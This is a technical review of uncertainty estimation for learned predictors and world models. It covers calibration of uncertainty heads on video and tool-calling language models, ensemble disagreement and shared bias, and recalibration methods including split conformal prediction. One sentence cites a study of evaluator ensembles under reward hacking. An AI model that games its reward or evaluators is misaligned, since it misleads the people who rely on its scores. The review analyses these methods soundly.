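The variable-threshold version's ECE differed by only about 0.0003 between the Brier score and cross-entropy. A small difference is expected because both are proper scoring rules.

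Mei and colleagues normally place a stop-gradient between the video model and the head. Removing it changed ECE by about 0.005 and maximum calibration error by about 0.003, which they did not consider significant, and training took more compute. The experiment measured only the head's calibration, so it does not show whether the head's loss damaged the video model's features, as Kirchhof and colleagues found with their predictor.

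With the stop-gradient in place, adding the head left video quality about the same. For example, SSIM, a standard measure of similarity to the real video, was 0.76 with the head and 0.75 without it. This small gain is probably due to chance, since the head's loss could not affect the video model.

By far the largest change came from diffusion forcing, a technique that gives each frame its own noise level. When Mei and colleagues used it to generate the confidence maps, ECE rose to about 0.33 and maximum calibration error to about 0.55, because the head's confidence became far too low. They suspect that recurrence is responsible, but left a full analysis to later work. Planners often generate predictions recurrently too, so a head that is calibrated under one way of generating video may need to be tested again under another.

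Mei and colleagues also prove that the head is calibrated if its training converges to an optimal solution. The proof relies on the use of a proper scoring rule, and it does not guarantee that a real head is calibrated, as the diffusion-forcing result illustrates.

### How calibration can be good when correlation is weak

C3's confidence correlated only weakly with the size of the error. On Bridge, the correlation was −0.373 for the fixed-threshold version and −0.172 for the variable-threshold version. On DROID, it was −0.149 for the variable-threshold version. The correlations are negative, as they should be, because confidence should fall as error rises. All three were statistically significant at the 99% level, but with so many elements, even a very weak correlation can be significant.

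A weak correlation is compatible with perfect calibration. If a head is calibrated, the covariance between q and the outcome b (1 for a large error and 0 otherwise) equals the variance of q. The correlation between them is therefore

corr(q, b) = sd(q)/sd(b).

The matched head from the cart example outputs 0.05 on smooth track and 0.35 on rough track, so q has a standard deviation of 0.15. Large misses make up 20% of cases, so b has a standard deviation of 0.40. The correlation between q and b is 0.15/0.40 = 0.375, even though the head is perfectly calibrated. If the true rates on the two halves were 15% and 25% instead, a perfectly calibrated head would have a correlation of only 0.125.

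C3 reports correlations with the size of the error, but thresholding the error discards much of that information. With ε = 0.5, errors of 0.01 and 0.4 both count as accurate, so the head isn't trained to give them different confidences.

The low correlations therefore do not contradict the calibration results, but they do mean that the confidence sorts elements only roughly. This could be because the errors are hard to predict from the available information or because the head fails to use that information, and the correlation alone is not enough to determine which.

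Mei and colleagues measured correlation with Shepherd's pi, which identifies outliers so that they do not skew the result. However, the outliers here may include the rare, very large errors that matter most for planning.

The multi-class version had a more serious problem, because its confidence tended to rise with the error, which gave the correlation the wrong sign. Mei and colleagues explain that most errors are small, so the ranges for large errors had too few training examples. When they set the top edge of the ranges at 0.2, the correlation became −0.130. They made this change after seeing the wrong sign, so −0.130 is weaker evidence than a result from a range chosen in advance, and it leaves out the large errors.

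Yet the multi-class version had a low average ECE. This is possible because its ECE is averaged over many narrow ranges. A head that always predicts each range's overall frequency would have a perfect ECE on every range, like the constant head on the cart's track.

Mei and colleagues also generated several videos from the same model and used the variance between them as a measure of uncertainty. This variance had a correlation of 0.42 with error, slightly stronger than the −0.36 for C3's head (the signs differ because the variance measures uncertainty and the head measures confidence). The raw noise used in generation had a correlation of −0.01. Mei and colleagues describe the head and the repeated generations as having comparable calibration, but these correlations only measure how well each method ranks predictions by error. The head's main advantage here is that it needs only one generation.

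### Unfamiliar scenes

To test C3 on unfamiliar scenes, Mei and colleagues recorded 50 trajectories on a real WidowX arm in a toy kitchen. Ten trajectories tested each of five changes: new background objects, different lighting, more clutter, new target objects or arrangements, and a towel or soft toy attached to the gripper.

Much of the evidence consists of heatmaps of individual trajectories. In one, C3's uncertainty rises as the arm approaches a skeleton in the background. In another, extreme lighting leads the video model to recolour the scene so that it resembles the training data, and the heatmap marks the recoloured areas as uncertain. These examples are encouraging, but a few selected videos cannot show how often the head misses an error or marks an accurate region as uncertain.

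The heatmaps are also easy to misread. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Mei and colleagues explain that blue means the head is confident a region is accurate, green means it is confident the region is wrong, and red means it is unsure. Changing the threshold can therefore completely change the heatmap. At strict thresholds, the background turned red, while the head was confident that the moving robot was wrong. A reader who took red to mean "most likely to be wrong" would mistakenly trust the robot more than the background.

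Mei and colleagues measure calibration in the unfamiliar scenes with a reliability diagram and conclude that it was only slightly worse than in familiar scenes. Beside the diagram they give an expected calibration error of 0.0998 and a maximum calibration error of 0.171. The sentence reporting these values refers to an earlier section that does not contain them, so it is unclear whether they describe the unfamiliar scenes or the ordinary Bridge test set.

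If the values do describe the unfamiliar scenes, they are good evidence that C3 can stay calibrated under moderate changes. They would still be averages over five quite different conditions, and ten trajectories per condition are too few to measure calibration precisely in each one. All 50 trajectories came from the same kind of arm in a toy kitchen like those in the training data, and the objects attached to the gripper did not noticeably change how it moved.

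Mei and colleagues state that their calibration guarantee holds only within the training distribution, and that calibration elsewhere depends on the diversity of the training data and the size of the distribution shift. They also present C3 as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Testing that claim would require measuring how well the confidence separates familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones, which is different from measuring whether it is calibrated on either.

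### Correctness heads on language models

The prediction target is simpler for language models than for video, because a head can predict whether an answer is correct. In an early example, *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024), a separate model was trained to predict confidence from the question and answer alone, without access to the language model's internal features. The researchers grouped similar questions and used the share of correct answers in each group as the target. They report that this generally gave better calibration than training on whether each answer was right or wrong.

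Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, studied language models that call software tools, where a wrong call might delete a user's files. They decoded text from each of the model's intermediate layers and measured how similar it was to the final tool call. Their estimator uses these similarities, along with the probability the model assigned to its own output, to predict whether the call is correct.

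One version of MICE uses logistic regression, which is a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid. The other uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees and has no sigmoid. Subramani and colleagues trained both on 1,500 examples and tested them on 750, using 50 tools from a synthetic data set. They also trained versions that had never seen the tool on which they were tested. The table shows a smoothed form of ECE, which avoids fixed bins:

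| Estimator | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's own probability | 0.184 | 0.229 | 0.312 |
| The same, adjusted with a histogram | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| MICE, logistic regression | 0.037 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| MICE, logistic regression, unseen tool | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.032 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| MICE, random forest, unseen tool | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.061 |

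On familiar tools, both versions were much better calibrated than the language model's own probability, but not significantly better than that probability adjusted with a histogram of past results. Logistic regression on the language model's probability alone performed about as well as the version with the extra features. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore seems to come from learning from right and wrong answers rather than from the model's internal layers.

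The estimators differed more in how useful they were for deciding whether to call a tool. Subramani and colleagues gave a correct call 1 point and no call 0. When a wrong call lost 1 point, the random forest scored 0.100 per query on Llama3-8B, compared with 0.055 for logistic regression, the sigmoid version, and 0.033 for the histogram. When a wrong call lost 9 points, a call was worth making only above a confidence of 0.9. Logistic regression then scored 0.000 on all three language models, no better than never calling a tool, while the random forest scored between 0.013 and 0.024. Logistic regression was well calibrated, but it was not useful at high risk because it did not separate the safest calls well enough from the rest.

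On unseen tools, the sigmoid version stayed about as well calibrated as before, while the random forest got worse. Neither version still had a statistically significant advantage in usefulness over the simple adjustments, which had trained on every tool. The test involved only a mild shift, because the new tools came from the same synthetic data set. An average of 15 test examples per tool is too few to show how calibration varied between tools.

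*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) adds uncertainty heads to language models to detect individual false claims in longer answers. The heads don't change the model or its answers, and trained versions are available for several open models, including Llama and Gemma 2. The paper reports better detection than other methods on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt. This is good evidence that the heads can rank claims by how likely they are to be false, even on unfamiliar prompts, but not that their scores are calibrated. An automatic process produced the training labels, so the heads could also learn its mistakes.

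### Heads that predict an overlap

Some quantities always lie between 0 and 1, so they don't require the clipping or squashing that distorts unbounded errors. One is the overlap between an object's predicted and true outlines, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Meta's Segment Anything models, which outline objects in images, estimate this overlap for each outline they produce.

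This estimate is an expected size, like u in the cart example, so it is calibrated if outlines with an estimate of 0.8 have an actual overlap of 0.8 on average.

*UncertainSAM* (2025) instead compares the built-in score with other measures of uncertainty for choosing which outlines to correct first. With the smallest model, the built-in score did only slightly worse than the paper's own measure. This suggests that the built-in score ranks outlines fairly well, but the comparison does not test its calibration.

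### Extra losses do not always help

Adding another training loss does not necessarily improve calibration. Ray and Srivastava (2026) tested four extra losses on an image classifier in *VOLTA*. One pushed the scores of the top two classes apart, one made the model reconstruct its representation of each class, one kept the classes' representations distinct, and one drew images of the same class together.

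The classifier had an ECE of 0.0244 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, when trained with all four losses. Removing one loss at a time gave values between 0.0225 and 0.0238, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so the test could have missed modest effects. The paper's main comparison gives an ECE of 0.010 for a version without any of the four losses, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

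VOLTA provides only indirect evidence about sigmoid heads. Its confidence comes from the classifier's own softmax, and the four losses shape the classifier's internal features. Unlike the losses in C3 and MICE, none of them compares a predicted probability of error with whether an error occurred. Ray and Srivastava's results are a reason to test whether any extra loss is worthwhile, but they do not show that training a head to predict errors is ineffective.

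They also compared VOLTA with other methods on unfamiliar data, measuring how often an image from a different data set received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. VOLTA had the best calibration on familiar images, with an ECE of 0.010, and scored 0.802 on this measure. A classifier that represents its classes in a curved space recognised unfamiliar images better, scoring 0.861, though its ECE was about nine times as large.

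## What does disagreement between several models reveal?

An uncertainty head learns from errors, so its estimate may have little basis when an input is unlike anything in its training data. An ensemble, which is several models trained for the same task, gives an uncertainty estimate without error targets. Engineers give the models the same input and measure how far apart their predictions are, which is called the ensemble disagreement. The models should agree where the training data determines the answer and may differ elsewhere.

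### Building an ensemble

Copies of a network trained identically would make identical predictions, so something has to vary between them. Designers can start each network from different random weights, show it the data in a different order, or give it a different resample of the data. A resample drawn with replacement contains on average only 63% of the distinct training cases. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found that resampling made their networks perform worse, and that random starting weights and shuffled data gave enough variety. They recommend using five networks by default.

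Each member usually has a variance head of its own. If member m predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m², and μ̄ is the average of the M means, the total variance is

(1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)².

The first term is the average stated variance, and the second is the variance of the means, or squared disagreement. Suppose five cart models predict 1.38, 1.39, 1.40, 1.41 and 1.42 m, each with a σ of 3 cm. The average stated variance is 9 cm². The variance of the means is 2 cm², so the disagreement is 1.4 cm. The total variance is 11 cm², which gives a combined σ of 3.3 cm.

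Disagreement between models doesn't measure randomness in the outcome. On gravel, five well-trained cart models may agree almost exactly on the cart's average stopping point, even though the actual stopping point varies by several centimetres from push to push. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. The spread of predictions from networks without variance heads was a worse measure of uncertainty than a variance learned with the Gaussian likelihood. Combining the two worked better still, especially far from the training points.

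Five members also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If their predictions were independent draws from a Gaussian, the measured standard deviation would typically be off by about a third.

### Mistakes that every member shares

Suppose five models predict 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.0 when the truth is 12. Their disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of their predictions, is 0.06, while their average is off by 2, more than 30 times as much.

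Each member's error is b + d_m, where b is the bias shared by all members and d_m is that member's own deviation. Here b is −2 and the deviations are 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0. Calculating the spread subtracts the ensemble's average from each prediction, which removes b, so the spread would still be 0.06 if the true value were 10.

If the deviations are independent, with mean zero and variance s², the expected values are:

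- squared error of the average prediction: b² + s²/M
- squared disagreement: s²(M − 1)/M

With five members and no shared bias, the disagreement is twice the typical error of the average, so it is too large an estimate of that error. A shared bias increases the error without changing the disagreement, and adding members reduces only s²/M. Disagreement can therefore be too high or too low, and the predictions alone don't show which. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for groups of AI models that score answers. Detecting a shared error requires an external reference or extra assumptions.

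*Wrong Together* (2026) measured how much error is shared among language models that simulate people's answers to questions. About 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all the simulators, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country tested. Subtracting a bias measured on seven countries reduced the average error on other countries from 0.194 to 0.129, but measuring that bias required knowing the true answers. As a check, subtracting an offset taken from unrelated questions raised the error to 0.246.

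In that study, disagreement also identified wrong differences between estimates better than it identified wrong absolute levels. One likely reason is that a constant bias cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another. If all five cart models predict 3 cm too far to the right, they can still show correctly which of two pushes sends the cart further, but not whether the cart will stop short of the wall.

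Shared mistakes also occur in world models. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated vehicle that steers around an obstacle. The world models were trained only on drives without collisions, so the data near the obstacle contained little variety in steering. As a result, the models greatly underestimated the effect of steering there. When Yu and colleagues moved the steering further from the recorded values, disagreement rose on average but fell in some cases. All the models shared the same error, so they agreed on the wrong outcome.

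Yu and colleagues then used different uncertainty scores to reject risky steering commands from a random controller. The vehicle stayed safe in 38% of 200 trials with ensemble disagreement, 60% with a measure of distance from the training data, and 91% with a score from a learned model of that data. Training the world model to respond more strongly to steering raised the ensemble's result only to 44%.

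### Disagreement compared with variance heads

The most useful early comparison for world models is *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021). It compares six uncertainty estimates that other researchers had used as reward penalties, all calculated from ensembles whose members have variance heads. The tests used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

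In the first test, Lu and colleagues trained models on recordings of one controller and measured their errors on recordings of others. For the second, they trained controllers inside the models without any penalty and chose five for which the models had most overestimated the reward. They then replayed those controllers' imagined steps in the real simulator. The table shows the rank correlation between each estimate and the squared error:

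| Estimate | HalfCheetah, other recordings | Hopper, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stated variance | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between two means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

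(The sixth estimate, the total variance, did about as well as the total standard deviation.)

The estimate in the first row uses only the variance heads, and the one in the second uses only disagreement between members. They ranked errors almost equally well, and combining them, as in the third row, was slightly better. The last two estimates depend on finer details of each member's predicted distribution and did much worse.

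On HalfCheetah, the best correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.61 when the controllers had exploited the model, though there was no such drop on Hopper. A planner is likely to exploit its model too, so a test on ordinary recordings may make an estimate look more useful than it will be during planning.

None of these figures measures calibration. Lu and colleagues also report linear correlations, which were lower. For the largest stated variance on HalfCheetah, the rank correlation was 0.78 and the linear correlation was 0.55. They found that no single number of members was best for all tasks. Estimates that take a maximum tend to grow as members are added, because a larger group is more likely to include an extreme value. A threshold chosen for five members may therefore not suit ten. The total standard deviation changed much less with the number of members.

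Lu and colleagues also found that the estimates were better at detecting large errors than inputs far from the training data. Low disagreement on an unfamiliar input is therefore not always a mistake, since the models can still predict it correctly.

Whether disagreement or the networks' own variance estimates rank errors better can depend on how the ensemble was trained. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) built ensembles of ten networks with variance heads to predict the energies of molecules. They trained some ensembles only on 5,000 accurate, computationally demanding calculations, and pre-trained others on 50,000 less demanding ones before training them on the accurate ones. Disagreement ranked errors less well than the variance heads on all four test sets without pre-training, but did as well or better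 on three of the four with it.

During training on the accurate calculations, the variance heads of the pre-trained ensembles became badly overconfident on new molecules. Their predicted variance fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared error, while the calibration of the disagreement between models changed much less. Tolloso and colleagues suggest that the heads kept predicting smaller variances as errors on the training data shrank, even though errors on new molecules had stopped shrinking.

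On configurations with higher energies than any in training, the ensembles ranked errors better than on familiar ones. But the calibration error of their total variance was about four times as large as on familiar ones without pre-training, and seven times as large with it. Checking only the ranking would have suggested that the uncertainty estimates had improved.

### Reading a head and an ensemble together

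A head and an ensemble can fail for different reasons, so it is useful to look at both. Each combination of high and low values has at least two plausible explanations:

| Head's estimate | Disagreement | Reassuring or simple explanation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The case is familiar and predictable | Every member is wrong in the same way, and the head never learned about such errors |
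| High | Low | The outcome is noisy, and the members agree on its average | The members share a bias that the head has learned to expect |
| Low | High | The members' deviations cancel, so their average is accurate | The input is unfamiliar, and the head's low value is a poor guess |
| High | High | The case is hard and the training data is thin | The error is small, and both estimates are too high |

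In the example where five models predict about 10 and the truth is 12, the spread between the models doesn't reveal their shared error. If they consistently miss by about 2 on this kind of input, a head trained on held-out errors can learn to output 2. It can't learn this if its training data lacks such inputs, and then the spread might be the only warning.

Only measured errors can decide which explanation is right, because neither signal uses the true outcome of the case in question. To compare them fairly, an engineer would:

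1. Choose one prediction to score, such as the ensemble's average. A head trained on a single member's errors may not describe the average.
2. Set a cutoff between high and low for each signal, using separate data.
3. Divide held-out cases into the four groups at each horizon.
4. Compare the errors in the groups, with intervals that come from resampling whole trajectories.

*Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) compares error rates when three classifiers that diagnose faults in machine bearings agree and when they disagree. Among 2,930 test cases with a low uncertainty score, the error rate was 63.7% when the classifiers disagreed and still 28.2% when they agreed. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but the uncertainty score already included some disagreement between the classifiers, so the comparison does not fully separate the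 two signals. After accounting for the other scores, the paper found no significant extra contribution from disagreement.

### Why RWM-U's disagreement is too small

RWM-U, the robot world model with five heads discussed earlier, shows that disagreement can rank errors well but understate their size. Over 100 steps, the released network's disagreement had a rank correlation of +0.90 with its error, but its coverage was 4.6% instead of 68%. Both figures come from 20 trajectories.

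From eight steps onwards, disagreement ranked errors better than a count of the steps so far. Singh also compared it with the size of the movement the model predicts at each step, which needs no extra computation. On 70 shorter stretches of the recordings, disagreement had the higher correlation with error at 100 steps, by 0.28 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.39). With models that Singh rebuilt and tested on 20 held-out trajectories, disagreement again ranked errors better than the step count at all four horizons tested.

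Singh gives three reasons why the disagreement is too small. The first is that it falls short even at one step, before errors can build up. One standard deviation of the released network's disagreement covered 16% of outcomes at that step. The network's error could include a bias that all members share, which their disagreement would not reveal.

The second is that the five heads share a trunk, which contains 89% of each member's parameters. If the trunk discards some information about the robot's motion, none of the heads can recover it, and they will probably make similar mistakes.

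Third, at each step of the rollout, the released code averages the five predictions and feeds the average back to all the members. At step 100, the members therefore start from the same imagined history and differ only in their predictions of the next step. Suppose five cart models differ by a few millimetres per step, each in its own direction. If each continued from its own predictions, they could be several centimetres apart after ten steps. If they all restart from the average at each step, they stay within a few millimetres of each other, however far the average has drifted from the real cart.

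Singh changed the rollout so that each member continued from its own predictions, and also trained fully separate models for comparison:

| Ensemble | Rollout | Trajectories | Coverage of one standard deviation at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, five heads | average fed to all | 20, possibly used in training | 4.6% |
| Released, five heads | each member on its own | 20, possibly used in training | 33% |
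| Rebuilt, five heads | each member on its own | 4 held-out | 46% |
| Rebuilt, five heads | each member on its own | 20 held-out | 42% |
| Five separate models | each member on its own | 4 held-out | 60% |
| Three separate models | each member on its own | 20 held-out | 48% |

Letting the members diverge had by far the largest effect. When they could diverge, separate models did better than heads on a shared trunk, by 6 percentage points in the larger test, even though that test used only three separate models. Five separate models reached 60% against a target of 68%, but that result comes from four trajectories, which are too few to rely on.

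It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the models being independent. The five separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters in total as the five heads. When Singh compared ensembles of equal size, the separate models still did better, but the test was too small to confirm the difference.

Singh reads RWM-U's penalty as a guard against errors in the next step, so the disagreement was arguably never meant to measure accumulated error. The change of rollout does not address the shortfall at that step. But anyone who read the disagreement at step 100 as a measure of distance from the real robot would be badly misled.

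### Unfamiliar actions and familiar dreams

RWM-U's recordings contain a single walking gait, whereas *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested whether disagreement still ranks errors when a world model receives less familiar actions. It used five versions of a model called PreJEPA, each trained from a different random starting point, on a simulated running robot. When the actions came from a controller trained for the task, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). With random actions it was 0.027 (−0.029 to 0.080), indistinguishable from zero.

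A further experiment varied the starting situations and the actions separately. Disagreement ranked errors less well as either became less familiar. This is a serious limitation, because unfamiliar cases are where an ensemble is supposed to help most. The correlations do not show whether disagreement was higher overall for random actions. If it was, it could still have been used to flag those predictions as doubtful as a group, even though it could not rank them within the group.

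The five PreJEPA models also shared a frozen image network, so they could all have lacked the same visual information. Vakalis did not test whether this caused the weak result.

Long rollouts can cause a different problem, in which predicted states become more like the training data as they become less accurate. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied world models from the Dreamer family, which compress images into an internal state and predict how that state changes. They trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next internal state, and measured its disagreement along 50-step rollouts on four simulated tasks. To measure the actual error, they decoded the robot's position from the internal state and compared it with the result of running the same actions in the simulator.

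Errors grew during the rollouts, but disagreement didn't. It stayed low in rollouts that began from states with low disagreement, and soon dropped to the same low level in those that began from states with high disagreement, although the predicted body positions were still wrong.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to the rollouts drifting towards well-known internal states. For example, the real cart may have hit a buffer while the world model shows it rolling smoothly along the middle of the track. All five members were trained on plenty of data from the middle of the track, so they agree on what happens next, even though the real cart is elsewhere. As in RWM-U, the disagreement concerns only the next step from the current imagined state and cannot show how far that state is from reality.

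Their evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional plots of the rollouts, which they describe as qualitative, and it is weaker than their evidence that disagreement fails to track error. They also chose the high-disagreement starting states for being extreme, so disagreement would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. That choice can't explain why disagreement stayed low in the other rollouts while the error grew.

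The drift may also make plans look better than they are. The imagined rollouts consistently overestimated rewards, while predictions updated with new images at each step were accurate. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar states tend to be ones where the robot is performing well, since a trained controller spends much of its time in such states.

RWM-U, which predicts body measurements directly, did not show this separation in its ranking. Berger and colleagues observed a similar contrast in an ensemble that predicts body measurements for HalfCheetah. Its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable, but its high uncertainty did give a warning. Disagreement that works well in one kind of world model therefore needs to be tested again in another.

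### Is an ensemble worth its cost?

An ensemble's main advantage is that it needs no record of past errors. It can estimate uncertainty for any input, including one unlike an uncertainty head's training data. Averaging the members' predictions also often improves accuracy.

Its ranking can also carry over to new models better than more elaborate scores do. Vakalis designed a score on PreJEPA that combined disagreement with distance from the training data, then applied it unchanged to two other kinds of world model:

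| World model | Disagreement alone | Combined score | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

The figures are rank correlations with error. The combined score improved the ranking on PreJEPA but was slightly worse than disagreement alone on the other two. All these tests used the same simulated robot and task, so they are limited evidence about other settings.

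The memory an ensemble needs depends on how much its members share. In Singh's rebuild of the robot model, a single network had about 1.4 million parameters. Five heads on one trunk had 2.0 million, and five separate networks would have about 7.1 million. Sharing the trunk saved little training time. On a 2017 laptop, the five-head version took about 4.5 hours to train, roughly as long as training five single networks one after another.

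Running the ensemble adds computation to every decision. The arena robot's planner needs 500 predicted steps per decision with one model, but 2,500 with five separate members. A head adds only a small calculation to each of the original 500 steps. With models that generate video, a robot might be able to plan in real time using a head but not an ensemble.

If an engineer has plenty of held-out errors from the conditions where the robot will work, a head is probably the better first choice, since it takes little compute and can learn about biases that an ensemble would miss. The case for an ensemble of separately trained models is stronger when the robot is likely to meet unfamiliar situations where nobody has measured errors. If the ensemble's spread is meant to reflect error that builds up over a rollout, each model should continue from its own predictions.

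## Can a miscalibrated head be corrected after training?

An engineer can often correct a miscalibrated head if it already ranks cases by expected error fairly well and if held-out errors are available from the conditions where the model will be used. Recalibration adjusts a trained model's uncertainty values using a separate calibration set. The predictor's weights stay fixed, so its predictions do not change.

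| Repair | Works on | What it fits | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | q | two numbers | a modest set with both large and small errors |
| Isotonic regression | q or u | the heights and edges of a staircase | enough cases on each step for a reliable error rate |
| One multiplier | σ | one number | the least |
| One multiplier per horizon | σ | one number for each horizon | separate trajectories that reach the longest horizon |
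| Auxiliary model | any output | many weights | the most |

### Refitting a probability

Platt scaling keeps the head's logit, z, and refits the sigmoid around it:

q′ = sigmoid(az + b).

The engineer chooses a and b to minimize cross-entropy on the calibration set. A value of a between 0 and 1 makes the head's predictions less extreme, and b shifts every logit by the same amount. Subtracting log 49 from each logit, which undid the resampling in an earlier example, corresponds to a = 1 and b ≈ −3.9. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a version with a single parameter, was surprisingly effective for most of the image and document classifiers they tested.

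Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits the step function that minimizes the squared difference from the outcomes without ever decreasing. It merges neighbouring groups whose error rates are out of order, so rates of 0.30 and 0.26 in two equally sized groups both become 0.28.

Fitting both methods to the 1,000 cart predictions from the worked example gives these values:

| Original q | Observed rate | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
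|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Platt scaling, with a = 0.76 and b = −0.10, reduces the expected calibration error from 0.062 to about 0.04. It worsens calibration in the lowest group, because its two parameters aren't enough to fit all five rates.

Isotonic regression reproduces the observed rates exactly because they already rise from group to group. Its calibration error on these cases is therefore zero, but it also reproduces the chance variation in those rates. With only 20 cases in each group, that variation would be larger than the original error.

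### What a monotone repair cannot do

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, and neither does Platt scaling as long as a is positive, so neither can correct a wrong ordering. Suppose a head gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three equally common stretches of track where the true rates of large misses are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Isotonic regression changes the values to 0.10, 0.25 and 0.25. The head is now calibrated, but it gives the second and third stretches the same value even though the second has more large misses.

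A function of q also cannot separate cases where the head gave the same value. The constant head from the half-smooth, half-rough track gives 0.20 everywhere, so any such function will replace 0.20 with another constant. The head that ignored the horizon has the same problem, because it gave 0.30 on rough track at both one step and ten. A separate fit for each horizon can correct this, because it uses the horizon, which q does not reflect.

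An auxiliary model, such as a small neural network that converts the original uncertainty into a new one, can fit more complicated curves. Laves and colleagues point out that a flexible enough auxiliary model can always recalibrate, even when the original uncertainty is uncorrelated with the real one. The new uncertainty would then be calibrated but wouldn't help distinguish more reliable predictions from less reliable ones.

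### Multiplying a standard deviation

For a stated σ, the simplest repair is to multiply every value by the same number, s. Under the Gaussian likelihood, the best multiplier over m calibration cases is

s = √((1/m) Σ e²/σ²).

If four cases have errors of 2, 3, 4 and 6 cm and stated σ values of 1, 1, 2 and 2 cm, the ratios of error to σ are 2, 3, 2 and 3, and s is 2.5.

An engineer can instead choose the multiplier that gives the right coverage, and the two rules can give very different multipliers. Suppose σ is 1 cm on the stretch where eight errors in ten are 1 cm and the other two are 6 cm. The formula gives a multiplier of 2.8, but the coverage rule would leave σ unchanged because an interval of ±1 cm already contains more than 68% of the errors.

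Laves and colleagues compared a single multiplier with an auxiliary network on four sets of medical images, using three kinds of image network. Every multiplier was above 1, ranging from 1.26 to 3.98, so the original uncertainty was too small in all twelve combinations. On their smallest data set, with 600 calibration images of breast tissue, the average gap between stated variance and squared error was (in hundredths, on outputs scaled to between 0 and 1):

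| Network | Original | One multiplier | Auxiliary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The auxiliary network more than tripled the error for DenseNet-201. Laves and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the calibration set, although its prediction intervals on the same data seemed better than those from the single multiplier. With 2,000 calibration images of hands, the auxiliary network matched or outperformed the multiplier for all three networks. A more flexible correction therefore seems worth trying only with a larger calibration set and a separate set to check the result.

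### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction also multiplies the stated uncertainty, but it chooses the multiplier in a way that guarantees a minimum coverage under one main assumption. To get intervals that contain a share c of outcomes, an engineer would:

1. Train the predictor and its head, then freeze them.
2. Run them on n calibration cases that they have not trained on.
3. Divide each actual error by the stated uncertainty, e/σ.
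4. Sort the n ratios from smallest to largest.
5. Take the ratio in position c(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.
6. Multiply σ by that ratio for each new case, and use the result as the half-width of the interval around the prediction.

Suppose we take one ratio at step 10 from each of nine calibration episodes of the cart and get 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8, 3.6 and 5.0. For 68% coverage, we use the seventh-smallest ratio, 2.8, because 0.68 × 10 = 6.8, which rounds up to 7. If the head outputs a σ of 2 cm in a new episode, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 5.6 cm.

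The assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy it. If there are no ties, the new ratio is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten ratios, so it has a 7 in 10 chance of being no larger than the seventh-smallest calibration ratio.

Coverage therefore lies between the target and the target plus 1/(n + 1). The proof of the upper limit in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) requires continuous scores, but the paper notes that adding a tiny amount of random noise breaks any ties. With nine episodes, 1/(n + 1) is 0.10, so coverage can exceed the target by up to ten percentage points. For example, targets of 61% and 70% both select the seventh ratio and so give the same 70%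 coverage.

Nine episodes are too few for a finite 95% interval, which needs at least 19. With nine, the required position in the sorted ratios is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth ratio, so only an infinitely wide interval has the guarantee.

Steps within an episode do not count as separate cases, so a thousand steps from each of nine episodes provide only nine exchangeable units.

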